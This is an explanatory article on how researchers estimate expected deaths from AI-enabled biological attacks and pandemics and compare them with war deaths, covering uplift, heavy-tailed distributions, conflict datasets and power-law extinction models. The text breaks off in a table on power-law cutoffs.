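# Estimates of deaths from AI-enabled biological threats, compared with deaths from war

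## What the estimates count and how they are put together

An AI-enabled biological threat is a deliberate biological attack that artificial intelligence (AI) makes more likely, more successful or deadlier. Researchers estimate how many people such attacks might kill so that AI developers and governments can decide which safeguards are worth their cost. The number of possible deaths is hard to interpret without a comparison, and war is an obvious one because it also involves deliberate killing and its death toll is on record.

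Wars kill people every year, including about 245,000 in 2025, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg of figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research programme at Uppsala University. There has been no confirmed engineered pandemic, meaning one that people start with a pathogen they built or modified. Nor had anyone carried out an AI-enabled biological attack by early 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Analysts can still rank the two dangers against each other because both can be expressed as deaths per year, though the war figure counts people who died last year and the pandemic figure is a projected average over future years.

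### Outbreaks, agents and attackers

Specialists classify outbreaks as natural, accidental or deliberate, but the origin can be hard to establish. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* gives the COVID-19 virus as an example of a case where this may be impossible. A joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China in 2021 called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, but the dispute continued. Most published figures cover only one origin. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulate natural epidemics. They exclude bioterrorism and laboratory accidents because modelling those would require assumptions about terrorist organisations and about safety practice in particular laboratories. Their results therefore do not measure the risk of an attack.

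Whether an agent is contagious matters as much as its origin. An agent that does not pass between people, such as anthrax, can kill only people exposed to the release, whereas a contagious one can go on to kill people far from it. Almost all the very large estimates therefore concern contagious agents. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible pathogen that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. This definition includes COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu but excludes the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

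Righetti's estimates count deaths from attacks by a "lone wolf", which he defines as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought biological weapons in the 1990s, falls outside the definition because more than five of its members worked on its weapons. Righetti grades more capable groups by staff, facilities and money, up to world-class teams that probably have state backing. He studies lone wolves because they are now among the least able to succeed, so AI could change their chances the most. His totals exclude the more capable groups, so they are closer to a lower bound on biological risk as a whole. Most of the biosecurity specialists whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

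An attacker also needs intent, not just skill. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, yet attacks remain extremely rare. An estimate that multiplies the number of capable people by the chance that each will attack depends heavily on that chance, for which there is very little data.

### The two roles of AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on text and can produce explanations, plans and advice. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, and can produce designs for new sequences or molecules. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, coined the term "biological design tools". He argued that language models mainly make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools mainly increase what the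 most capable people could do, including making pathogens worse than any found in nature. He acknowledged that much of this was speculative.

In an estimate, wider access raises the probability of a successful attack, other things equal, and a higher ceiling on harm raises the number of deaths if an attack succeeds. An estimate based on a chatbot advising a novice can therefore leave the number of deaths per epidemic unchanged, but one based on design tools has to adjust it.

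The boundary between language models and biological design tools is becoming less firm. Sandbrink himself expected language models to let people operate design tools in plain language. In 2026 Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expected AI agents to use whole suites of specialised tools within a few years. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years. Most of these tools have nothing to do with weapons, so the count is a measure of the field's growth and a poor guide to danger.

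### The general formula

Nearly every estimate, however elaborate, is a version of one sum:

**Expected annual deaths = (annual probability of an event) × (mean deaths per event), added up over all types of event.**

The expected number of deaths per year is E = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …, where each p is the yearly probability of one type of event and each m is its conditional severity, the mean number of deaths if it happens. For events that can happen several times a year, p is the expected number of events per year. The types must not overlap, or the sum will count some deaths twice.

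Suppose, as an invented example, that without the AI capability in question, ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting an epidemic, and such an epidemic kills a million people on average. The chance of an epidemic in a given year is then about 1 in 1,000, and expected deaths are 1,000 a year. This is the baseline for estimating how much AI changes the risk.

Suppose that an AI system raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using AI, is 2 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year, so AI adds 2,000. But the proper baseline is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the system. If a search engine and a good textbook would have brought the same groups to 2 in 10,000 anyway, the baseline is 2,000 deaths a year and AI adds only 1,000.

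*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a sceptical review, calls this difference "marginal risk" and judges studies by whether they measure it. An early exercise in which students questioned chatbots about biological attacks could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group using the internet alone. The review's finding of no immediate risk is out of date, since it rests on tests of models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 and later systems are far more capable, but its point about baselines still holds.

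### Why the mean and the median part ways

A danger might have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and otherwise kill no one. The median year, the middle one when all possible years are ranked by deaths, would have zero deaths. The mean would be 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. There would be about a 90% chance of no deaths in a century, even though the risk would equal, on average, that of a small war that killed 10,000 people every year.

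Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large events account for most of the total. Severity can be heavy-tailed too, separately from the chance that an event happens. Suppose that nine epidemics in ten kill 10,000 people and the tenth kills 10 million. The median death toll is then 10,000, but the mean is 1,009,000. The formula requires the mean, so using the median gives an answer about a hundred times too small.

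Madhav and colleagues simulate 100,000 versions of next year, many with few or no deaths, and average the deaths across them to get a figure they call "average annual loss". They also warn that a short historical record tends to make extreme events look less likely than they are, since the largest possible events have probably not happened yet. Similarly, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, use data on terrorism and war to argue that, if the sizes of attacks follow the pattern they assume, most expected casualties come from rare catastrophes, and a typical person is far more likely to die in one of those than in a smaller, more common attack. The objection to such averages is that they depend on assumptions about events nobody has seen, and two honest analysts can make very different assumptions.

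Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that great-power wars account for most war deaths in history. The death count for a year without such a war is therefore a poor guide to the long-run average, just as a year without a pandemic is for disease.

Published figures often also reflect estimators' uncertainty about the mean itself. Righetti puts the baseline for lone-wolf epidemics at about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% credible interval of 146 to 35,000 (he believes there is a 90% chance that the true value lies in this range). The 2,000 is the middle of his distribution of possible means. The average of that distribution would be higher, because the interval extends much further above 2,000 than below it. Estimators can quote either figure, but readers should know which one it is.

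### What counts as a death

There is no single definition of a war death. UCDP counts people killed directly by armed force, in three categories that do not overlap: conflicts involving a state, conflicts between organised non-state groups, and "one-sided violence", the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or a formally organised group. The count includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment. UCDP treats a conflict or perpetrator as active in any year when the deaths reach 25. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes the counting as highly conservative, with a low, a best and a high estimate for each event.

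Famine and disease are missing. UCDP leaves them out because they are hard to attribute, and Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts based on where they occurred* (2026) warns that they can make the tolls much larger. Other datasets draw the boundary elsewhere, as Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths* sets out:

| Dataset | Whose deaths | Causes included |
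|---|---|---|
| UCDP | Combatants and civilians | Fighting and deliberate attacks |
| Project Mars | Combatants | Fighting |
| Correlates of War (war data) | Combatants | Fighting, disease, starvation |
| Conflict Catalog | Combatants and civilians | Fighting, disease, starvation |

Including famine deaths can greatly increase an estimate of deaths from war. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* reports that about as many people died in great famines linked to war between 1980 and 2024 as in the wars themselves. That comparison excludes famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people.

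Epidemic deaths have a similar problem. Recorded deaths are those that authorities attribute to the disease. Excess deaths are all deaths above the number that past trends would predict, whatever the cause. For COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, Madhav and colleagues cite 5.42 million recorded deaths and a WHO-based estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths, 2.7 times as many. Excess deaths were about ten times recorded deaths in India, but only slightly higher in the United States. Excess deaths include patients who died because overloaded hospitals could not treat them. Lockdowns also lowered the figure by preventing deaths from traffic accidents and influenza, so in a few countries it fell below zero. Madhav and colleagues' simulations count deaths caused directly by infection, recorded or not. By that measure, COVID-19 would have killed about 11 to 12 million people in those two years.

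When excess deaths from an epidemic are compared with UCDP's count for a war, the epidemic looks worse partly because excess deaths include indirect deaths and UCDP's count does not. A fair comparison uses direct deaths for both or excess deaths for both. Even then, the two counts can overlap, because UCDP's definition of arms includes biological weapons. A government or named group that killed 25 or more civilians with one would appear in the war statistics as a perpetrator of one-sided violence, while a lone attacker with no such group would not. The definitions leave it unclear whether UCDP would count the death of a person who caught the disease weeks later on another continent.

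### Capability, uptake and defence

Every estimate of how much AI adds to the threat depends on assumptions about capability, uptake and defence. Capability is how much the AI system raises an attacker's chance of success. Uptake is how many would-be attackers use it, and whether its availability leads more people to attempt an attack. Defence is everything that could prevent an attack or limit its harm, including controls on the AI system, checks on orders of synthetic DNA, policing, vaccines and treatment.

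The invented example assumed that AI's capability raises each group's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and that all ten groups use AI. If only five do, expected deaths are 2,000 a year, of which AI adds 1,000. If all ten do and ten more join in because the task now looks feasible, a possibility Sandbrink raises, the total is 6,000 and AI adds 5,000. AI adds five times as many deaths in the second case, even though the system and its capability are the same.

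Test results mostly measure capability, so Peppin and colleagues want analysis of the whole chain from intention to release, not just scores on biological knowledge. Righetti's estimate that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year assumes that future systems pass set thresholds of usefulness to an attacker and that nobody adds further safeguards in response.

Comparing expected deaths after new defences with the baseline from before them understates AI's contribution. Suppose that new measures stop nine attacks in ten in the case with twenty groups. Expected deaths fall from 6,000 to 600 a year, below the original baseline of 1,000. Without AI, the same measures would have lowered that baseline to 100, so AI still multiplies the risk by six and accounts for 500 of the 600 expected deaths.

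## Deaths from war and epidemics on record

### The latest count of war deaths

Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's release *UCDP* (2026). Governments and armed groups deliberately killed about 76,500 civilians, and fighting between non-state groups such as Mexican drug cartels killed about 14,500 people. The remaining deaths, roughly 153,600, occurred in conflicts involving a state, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

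WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives a total of 187,000 for 2024, so deaths rose by almost a third in 2025. The siege and massacres at El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region, may account for the whole increase. Geo News' *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, puts the dead there at some 60,000. Without them, the toll for 2025 would have been about 185,000.

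Yearly counts also change after publication. UCDP first recorded almost 160,000 deaths for 2024, in *Organized violence 1989-2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*. A year later, UCDP's figure for 2024 was 17% higher. The count for 2025 could grow too. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which uses the same data, gives 245,000 deaths for 2025 in a news item but more than 255,000 in its annual report, *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026).

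These differences are small compared with the changes from year to year. UCDP's count of battle deaths rose from 52,610 in 2019 to 276,893 in 2022, when wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine coincided, then fell to 128,439 in 2024, according to *The Peace That Never Came*, a personal website that charts the data. As Our World in Data points out, deaths from conflict vary much more than deaths from heart disease or cancer, and conflict can go from a rare cause of death one year to a leading cause the next.

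### Deaths that the war datasets leave out

Our World in Data's *Counting world conflict deaths* explains that the series from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, leaves out indirect deaths, as UCDP's count does. The Correlates of War data cover only soldiers, but include those who died of diseases they caught in the war theatre, a major cause of soldiers' deaths in older wars.

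The Conflict Catalog, which the researcher Peter Brecke compiled for the years 1400 to 2000, is the broadest of these datasets. In notes in Our World in Data's *Notes on five sources of the world conflict death rate since 1989* (2018), Brecke writes that he is sure his sources vary significantly in how much they cover indirect deaths from disease and starvation. The catalog is also incomplete for the distant past and for places outside Europe, according to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023).

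Turning this catalogue into yearly figures requires more assumptions. Where Brecke gives a death toll, it covers the whole conflict. Our World in Data's *Global deaths in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2026) spreads that toll evenly over the years the conflict lasted, which understates deaths in the worst years. Many conflicts in the catalogue have no death toll, and Our World in Data counts each of them as 32 deaths, the minimum for inclusion. A war that killed thousands but has no recorded toll therefore adds only 32 deaths to the total.

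There is little good evidence on how much indirect deaths would add to UCDP's count. The World Peace Foundation found that great famines linked to war killed about as many people as the wars themselves. Applying that ratio would double UCDP's count for 2025 to about 490,000, but would leave out smaller famines and most deaths from disease. Triage Method, a general health website, gives a range of 3 to 15 indirect deaths for each direct one, which would raise the 2025 total to between 1 million and 3.9 million. Applying one ratio to all wars is hard to defend because the ratio varies greatly with how poor the country was before the war, how many people fled and whether aid could reach them. Doubling the count gives a cautious minimum, and the upper end of Triage Method's range probably describes only the worst cases.

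### The average with and without the world wars

World wars have caused most war deaths, so an average has to cover a period that includes them, which a single year's count cannot do. Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good), analysed the Conflict Catalog in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024). He reports an average of 3.83 million conflict deaths a year in a later post, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (2024). He calculated the share of the world's population killed in conflicts each year from 1900 to 2000, corrected it for missing records and applied the average share to the 2021 population.

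Grilo prints the wrong multiplication beside this figure, repeating the one for epidemics, which gives 2.28 million. But a rough check suggests that 3.83 million is the right order of magnitude. That figure implies that wars killed 0.048% of the world's population in an average year, or 4.9% over the 101 years. The Second World War killed over 70 million people, including those who died of famine and disease, according to Urban Cruise Ship's *Health and Safety*. That was about 3% of the 2.3 billion people then alive. The First World War is commonly said to have killed 20 million, or about 1.1% of a population of 1.8 billion. Together, the two wars account for more than four-fifths of the 4.9%.

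On these numbers, the Second World War alone accounts for about 2.4 million of the 3.83 million deaths a year. Removing it leaves about 1.4 million, and removing the First World War as well leaves between 500,000 and 600,000. These figures are approximate because the Conflict Catalog may use different tolls for the two wars. The last figure is close to UCDP's count for 2025 after doubling to include indirect deaths. Multiplying Grilo's average in the same way would count many indirect deaths twice, because Brecke's data already include them.

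Estimates of war deaths thus vary from about half a million to nearly 4 million a year, depending mainly on whether they include two events. Excluding those events makes sense only if wars of that size have become much less likely than they were in the first half of the twentieth century.

### The sizes of wars and the dispute over decline

Statisticians have approached that question through the sizes of wars. Many use a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a size falls as a fixed power of that size:

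**P(size > x) = (m/x)ᵃ**

Here m is the smallest size to which the pattern applies, and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of any real record tends to keep rising as the record gets longer and includes larger events.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted a power-law tail to battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The exponent was about one half. A war ten times as deadly is therefore only about a third as common, so the largest war in the record dominates the average.

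The mean death toll of wars cannot be infinite in practice, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb accounted for this limit in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), a study of conflicts over 2,000 years. They transformed the death tolls into a variable with no upper limit, fitted the tail of that variable, and converted the result back into deaths. The resulting mean was finite and considerably larger than the plain average of the recorded conflicts. If they are right, even an average that includes both world wars is too low, because the worst war that the fitted distribution allows has not yet happened.

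Both studies bear on the claim that war has declined. Its best-known advocate, the psychologist Steven Pinker, points to the absence of war between great powers since 1945 and to the fall in battle deaths relative to world population. Clauset tested whether the relative peace since 1945 could be due to chance. He built models in which the rate of new wars and the distribution of their sizes never change, and compared the simulated histories with the real one. Similar periods were not unusual in the simulations. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Cirillo and Taleb likewise found no trend in the time between very large conflicts.

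Given these results, 80 years without a world war is weak evidence for dropping the world wars from the average. The results do not prove that the danger is unchanged, however. Very large wars are so rare that the tests could easily miss a decline, and Clauset accepts that the proposed causes of the long peace may be real.

Part of the dispute is over which population to divide battle deaths by. According to *Is War Less Deadly?*, Pinker uses world population, while the political scientist Bear Braumoeller preferred the populations of the countries at war. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so by Pinker's measure a war today is less than a third as deadly as one that killed the same number of people then. Braumoeller's measure is better for judging how destructive wars are for the countries that fight them. World population is more suitable for a comparison with pandemics,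 because they can reach anyone.

Long-run trends also depend on how researchers fill the gaps in old records. In *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths* (2024), Grilo finds that conflict deaths as a share of world population fell by about 24% per century from 1400 to 2000, although the passage of time explains only 8% of the variation. His analysis assumes that the records capture 4% of conflict deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900, in line with Brecke's guesses. This correction multiplies the deaths of 1400 by 25 and leaves those of 2000 unchanged. On its own, it would produce a fall of more than 40% per century, so the share based on recorded deaths alone would have risen.

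### Four yearly averages for epidemics

Estimates for epidemics differ by less than those for war, but the agreement is partly accidental. *Pandemic risk* (2018), by Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers, gives the lowest widely cited figure, about 720,000 expected deaths a year from pandemic influenza. Madhav and colleagues' estimate is more than three times as high. Grilo has produced two estimates from the historical record, the first in *Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness* (2024).

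| Estimate | Deaths per year | What it covers | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, Jamison and Summers | 720,000 | Pandemic influenza | Expected losses from modelled risk |
| Madhav and colleagues | 2.5 million | Pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses | 100,000 simulated years |
| Grilo, 1500–2023 | 1.6 million | Recorded epidemics | Deaths per person per year, applied to 8.12 billion people |
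| Grilo, 1900–2023 | 2.3 million | Recorded epidemics | Average share of the population killed each year, applied to 7.95 billion people |

The last figure becomes about 2.4 million with the population of 2026.

Adding coronaviruses explains only half of the gap between the first two estimates. Madhav and colleagues attribute 890,000 deaths a year to new coronaviruses and 1.6 million to influenza, so their figure for influenza alone is more than double that of Fan, Jamison and Summers. Their model corrects for unreported deaths and allows for changes in population since an earlier version that covered only influenza. They separately estimate another 26,000 deaths a year from viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola.

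In a study published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Madhav and colleagues concede that their average of 2.5 million deaths a year may look too high at first because a typical year has far fewer. In nine out of ten simulated years, no respiratory epidemic begins that kills more than about 1,400 people. The chance that one killing at least 10 million begins in a given year is 4.2%, and for 100 million it is 0.6%. Pandemics with more than 50 million deaths make up 1.4% of the simulated events but cause 68% of the deaths. Without those that kill more than 100 million, the average would fall to about 1.4 million.

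The upper part of that curve is uncertain. Madhav and colleagues give no confidence interval for the average, because the only one they could calculate would reflect just the random sampling of simulated years and would look falsely precise. They also acknowledge that a truly massive pandemic might provoke a much stronger response than they assume, which would make their estimate too high, or might cause society to collapse, which would make it too low.

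In other respects their figure is a minimum. The model leaves out bacteria, insect-borne diseases, and unknown pathogens. It also excludes deaths after the acute phase of a pandemic ends, even if the disease keeps circulating. HIV/AIDS, which the model leaves out, has killed about 42 million people, according to Globechart's *Pandemics Through History*. That averages nearly a million deaths a year since doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

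Grilo's figures involve no simulation, but they depend just as much on choices of method. For the first figure, he divided 160 million recorded epidemic deaths since 1500 by the 808 billion person-years lived in that period, which gives about 2 deaths per 10,000 people per year. This method gives more weight to recent centuries, when more people were alive, and uses the recorded death tolls without adjustment.

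In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Grilo uses the same data but corrects for missing records, as he did for wars, and weights every year equally. The average since 1500 is then 0.236% of the population a year. In a population of 8.12 billion, that would be about 19 million deaths a year, twelve times his other figure.

Most of the increase comes from the sixteenth century, when diseases from Europe and Africa reached the Americas. In Grilo's corrected series, epidemics killed 10.3% of humanity in 1520 alone. The blogger Jeff Kaufman objected that this could not happen again, because no large population today lives cut off from the diseases of the rest of the world. Grilo agreed. He considers the years before 1900 less informative about the present, so he calculated the average for 1900 to 2023. The later starting date avoids the worst gaps in the records, but the resulting average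 depends on very few pandemics.

### How much depends on 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic accounts for a large share of the epidemic average, as the Second World War does of the war average. Estimates of its toll range from 17 million to 50 million, according to Globechart, or between 0.9% and 2.8% of a world population of about 1.8 billion. Scaled to the population of 2021 and spread over the 124 years from 1900 to 2023, that is about 600,000 to 1.8 million deaths a year, or between a quarter and more than three-quarters of Grilo's average of 2.3 million a year.

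COVID-19's official toll was 6.7 million by early 2023, but excess deaths were closer to 21 million, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An illustrated history of the world's deadliest epidemics* (2023). By the same calculation, COVID-19 has a much smaller effect, adding between 55,000 and 170,000 deaths a year.

The uncertainty about 1918 also makes it hard to check the simulations against history. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, a pandemic that kills 0.86% of the world's population has a 1-in-100 chance of starting in any year, and one that kills 2.8% has a 1-in-1,000 chance. If the 1918 influenza killed 17 million people, it was roughly a once-in-a-century event by these estimates, which fits the record well. If it killed 50 million, either people in the twentieth century were very unlucky or the simulations underestimate how often such pandemics occur.

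### Fitting a distribution to four centuries of epidemics

A longer record can make estimates less dependent on one pandemic. Marani, Katul, Pan and colleagues (2021) assembled data on large epidemics over the four centuries from 1600 in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. Grilo took his historical death tolls from their dataset and added COVID-19.

Marani and colleagues analysed how often epidemics start separately from how severe they are. They measured severity by intensity, which is deaths divided by the world population and by the epidemic's duration, so that they could compare a small, fast epidemic in 1650 with a large, slow one in 1950. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to these intensities, which is somewhat flexible for moderate epidemics but behaves like the ordinary Pareto distribution for extreme ones. The frequency of epidemics varied widely over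 the four centuries, but the distribution of intensity kept much the same shape.

That stability allows a forecaster to combine recent and old data. In simplified form, when the result is small:

**Yearly chance of an epidemic above intensity x ≈ (epidemics starting per year) × (share of epidemics above x)**

The rate of new epidemics can be estimated from recent decades, and the share that exceed a given intensity from all four centuries of records. If two epidemics start each year and 1 in 200 exceeds that intensity, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is about 1%. Doubling the rate of new epidemics doubles that chance, even if no recent epidemic has been severe. Marani and colleagues found that the probability of an epidemic falls slowly as intensity rises, which makes extreme epidemics more likely than short records suggest.

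The probabilities Marani et al. published in 2021 should no longer be used, because the journal issued a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in 2023. According to Likelier, a website that estimates everyday and catastrophic risks, a coding error had inflated the original figures. However, Likelier may be unreliable on the corrected values. It puts the yearly chance of a pandemic with more than a million deaths at 0.5% to 1.5% and cites the Center for Global Development in support, but the study by Madhav and colleagues that the Center published gives 6.3%.

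In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan adapted Marani and colleagues' work to work out how much governments should spend on vaccine capacity before a pandemic begins. This calculation needs the average loss per year, so it must convert intensities back into deaths and sum over the whole distribution, including epidemics larger than any on record. With a slowly decaying tail, the result depends heavily on where the sum stops. The working paper came out some months before the correction, so any of its results that rely on the 2021 probabilities need recalculating.

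In Grilo's corrected data, epidemic deaths as a share of population have fallen by about 65% per century since 1500, much faster than war deaths. More than half of this decline also comes from his correction for missing records, though in this case some decline would remain without it. Better sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics are plausible reasons. An average over several centuries may therefore overstate the present danger from natural epidemics. However, Madhav and colleagues note that diseases are crossing from animals to people more often, which raises the danger. Historical averages cannot show which of these trends will matter more.

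### Deaths that belong in both columns

War contributes to deaths from disease. Madhav and colleagues explain that armed conflict damages the systems that detect outbreaks, so a disease can spread for longer before anyone responds. Conflict also drives people from their homes, and they carry infections with them. Distrust of government makes outbreaks even harder to control. The team cites the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 in North Kivu, a conflict-ridden province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to show how much governance and behaviour affect the spread of disease.

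Some deaths are counted in both war and epidemic statistics. A soldier who caught influenza at the front in 1918 and died of it counts as a war death in the Correlates of War data and as an epidemic death in any estimate of that pandemic's toll. In the Conflict Catalog, the overlap also includes civilians, because Brecke tries to count those who died of disease as a result of war. Nobody has worked out how many of the deaths in his catalogue are also in Marani and colleagues' epidemic dataset.

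Estimates of pandemic deaths based on excess deaths can also include war deaths, because excess deaths can have any cause. The WHO's researchers divided the excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 into categories, one of which was deaths unrelated to COVID-19, such as those from wars. A war that broke out during the pandemic would therefore have raised the disease's apparent death toll.

Double counting does the most harm when someone adds the war and epidemic columns or subtracts one from the other. Grilo's 3.83 million war deaths and 2.3 million epidemic deaths, for example, do not add up to 6.1 million separate deaths, because deaths from wartime disease can be in both figures. UCDP's count and Madhav and colleagues' simulations overlap very little, because UCDP counts people killed by armed force and the simulations cover people killed by infection. But UCDP's count is for one year without a world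 war, while the simulated average includes pandemics larger than any in living memory. Grilo's two averages treat rare disasters more evenly, but some deaths are in both.

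## Estimates for pandemics and wars larger than any on record

Biological attacks have killed few people compared with wars or natural epidemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie grouped the recorded cases by number of deaths and estimated that there is roughly one attack a year that kills up to 10 people, one every ten years that kills 100 to 1,000, and one a century that kills 10,000 to 100,000. Multiplying each frequency by its death toll and adding the results gives about 110 to 1,100 deaths a year, less than half a percent of UCDP's count of war deaths for 2025.

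Nearly all of that total comes from the largest class, for which there is little evidence. Histories of biological warfare list 18 uses or possible uses by states between 1915 and 2000, about one every five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved that rate because many of the cases occurred during great-power wars, which are rare. They based severity on Japan's attacks in China, one of which started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, and on two disease outbreaks of disputed origin.

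Estimates for pandemics and wars larger than any on record have to come from models. Millett and Snyder-Beattie built three to estimate the probability of human extinction. A comparison with war doesn't require an outcome that extreme, but two of the models also give probabilities for smaller catastrophes.

### A survey and a laboratory model

One model is a survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Their median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the answers were probably unreliable, partly because the survey did not account for who chose to respond.

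Another model starts from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a 2015 risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious a risk, and multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.

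The step before that last assumption is more useful for comparison with war. Gryphon estimated that a laboratory outbreak of unmodified influenza could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Combining the low ends of the two ranges gives 640 expected deaths a year, and combining the high ends gives 640,000. Half of the deaths in either figure would come from misuse and half from accidents.

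### The power-law calculation

The remaining model extends a pattern in past attacks to sizes that nobody has seen. Earlier studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons had found that the sizes of attacks follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.5. If the smallest attack kills one person, the formula is:

**P(deaths > x) = x^(−0.5) = 1/√x**

The chance that an attack kills more than 1,000 people is then about 1 in 30. The square root of 5 billion is about 70,700, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is about 1 in 70,700, or 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, so this is also the yearly probability. They also assume that one in ten attacks of that size would lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. The yearly risk of extinction is therefore about 0.0000014, or 1.4 in a million.

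Their calculation for wars has the same form. It uses data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, with an exponent of 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war begins roughly every two years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that biological weapons would cause the deaths in one such war in ten, and that one in ten of those wars would end in extinction:

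**0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000005, or 0.5 in a million per year**

On these figures, biological terrorism is almost three times as likely as biological warfare to end humanity. But this ranking depends on the share of giant wars attributed to biological weapons. A war of any kind that kills more than 5 billion people has a yearly probability of about 1 in 19,000, nearly four times that of a terrorist attack of the same size.

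Multiplying each extinction probability by a population of 8 billion puts the models in the same units as war deaths:

| Model | Yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths per year from extinction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (engineered pandemic) | About 220 in a million | 1.8 million |
| Laboratory research | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million | 130 to 6,400 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 in a million | 11,000 |
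| Power law, biological warfare | 0.5 in a million | 4,000 |

The estimate in the survey row spreads the 2% evenly over 2008 to 2100. It is more than a hundred times higher than the estimate in any other row, so a reader's view of the danger depends mostly on whether they trust that survey.

The calculations behind both power-law rows start the curve at one death, which suits neither set of data. The bioterrorism rate of one incident a year comes from 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anybody; many such incidents are hoaxes or threats. If the curve applies only to attacks that kill, the yearly risk of extinction from bioterrorism falls by a factor of 42, to about 1 in 30 million. The war data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Starting that curve at 1,000 deaths makes a war that kills 5 billion people 17 times as likely and raises the yearly risk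 of extinction from biological warfare to about 9 in a million. With both corrections, biological warfare is more than 250 times as likely as bioterrorism to cause extinction, whereas the published estimates rank bioterrorism as the more likely cause.

The corrected war figure is hard to believe because it implies that about one war in 560 would kill more than 5 billion people. Braumoeller's fit to battle deaths is less extreme, but it still gives a 3-in-10,000 chance that a given war would kill 8 billion.

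The terrorism exponent also probably does not describe deaths from disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is by Aum Shinrikyo, whose chemical attacks killed 22 people and injured thousands. The data therefore seem to count injuries as well as deaths, and to combine biological attacks with chemical ones, whose effects are not contagious.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie present all their results as order-of-magnitude guesses. They still consider the laboratory and power-law models conservative, because historical data cannot reflect technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons.

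### How the choice of curve changes the answer

One common way to rein in a power law at extreme sizes is to add a cutoff, a factor that hardly affects small events but makes very large ones much rarer. With a cutoff at 100 million deaths, the formula for attacks becomes:

**P(deaths > x) = x^(−0.5) × e^(−x/100,000,000)**

The cutoff of 100 million is an invented figure, chosen to show the effect:

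| Deaths exceeded | Power law | Power law with cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,010 |
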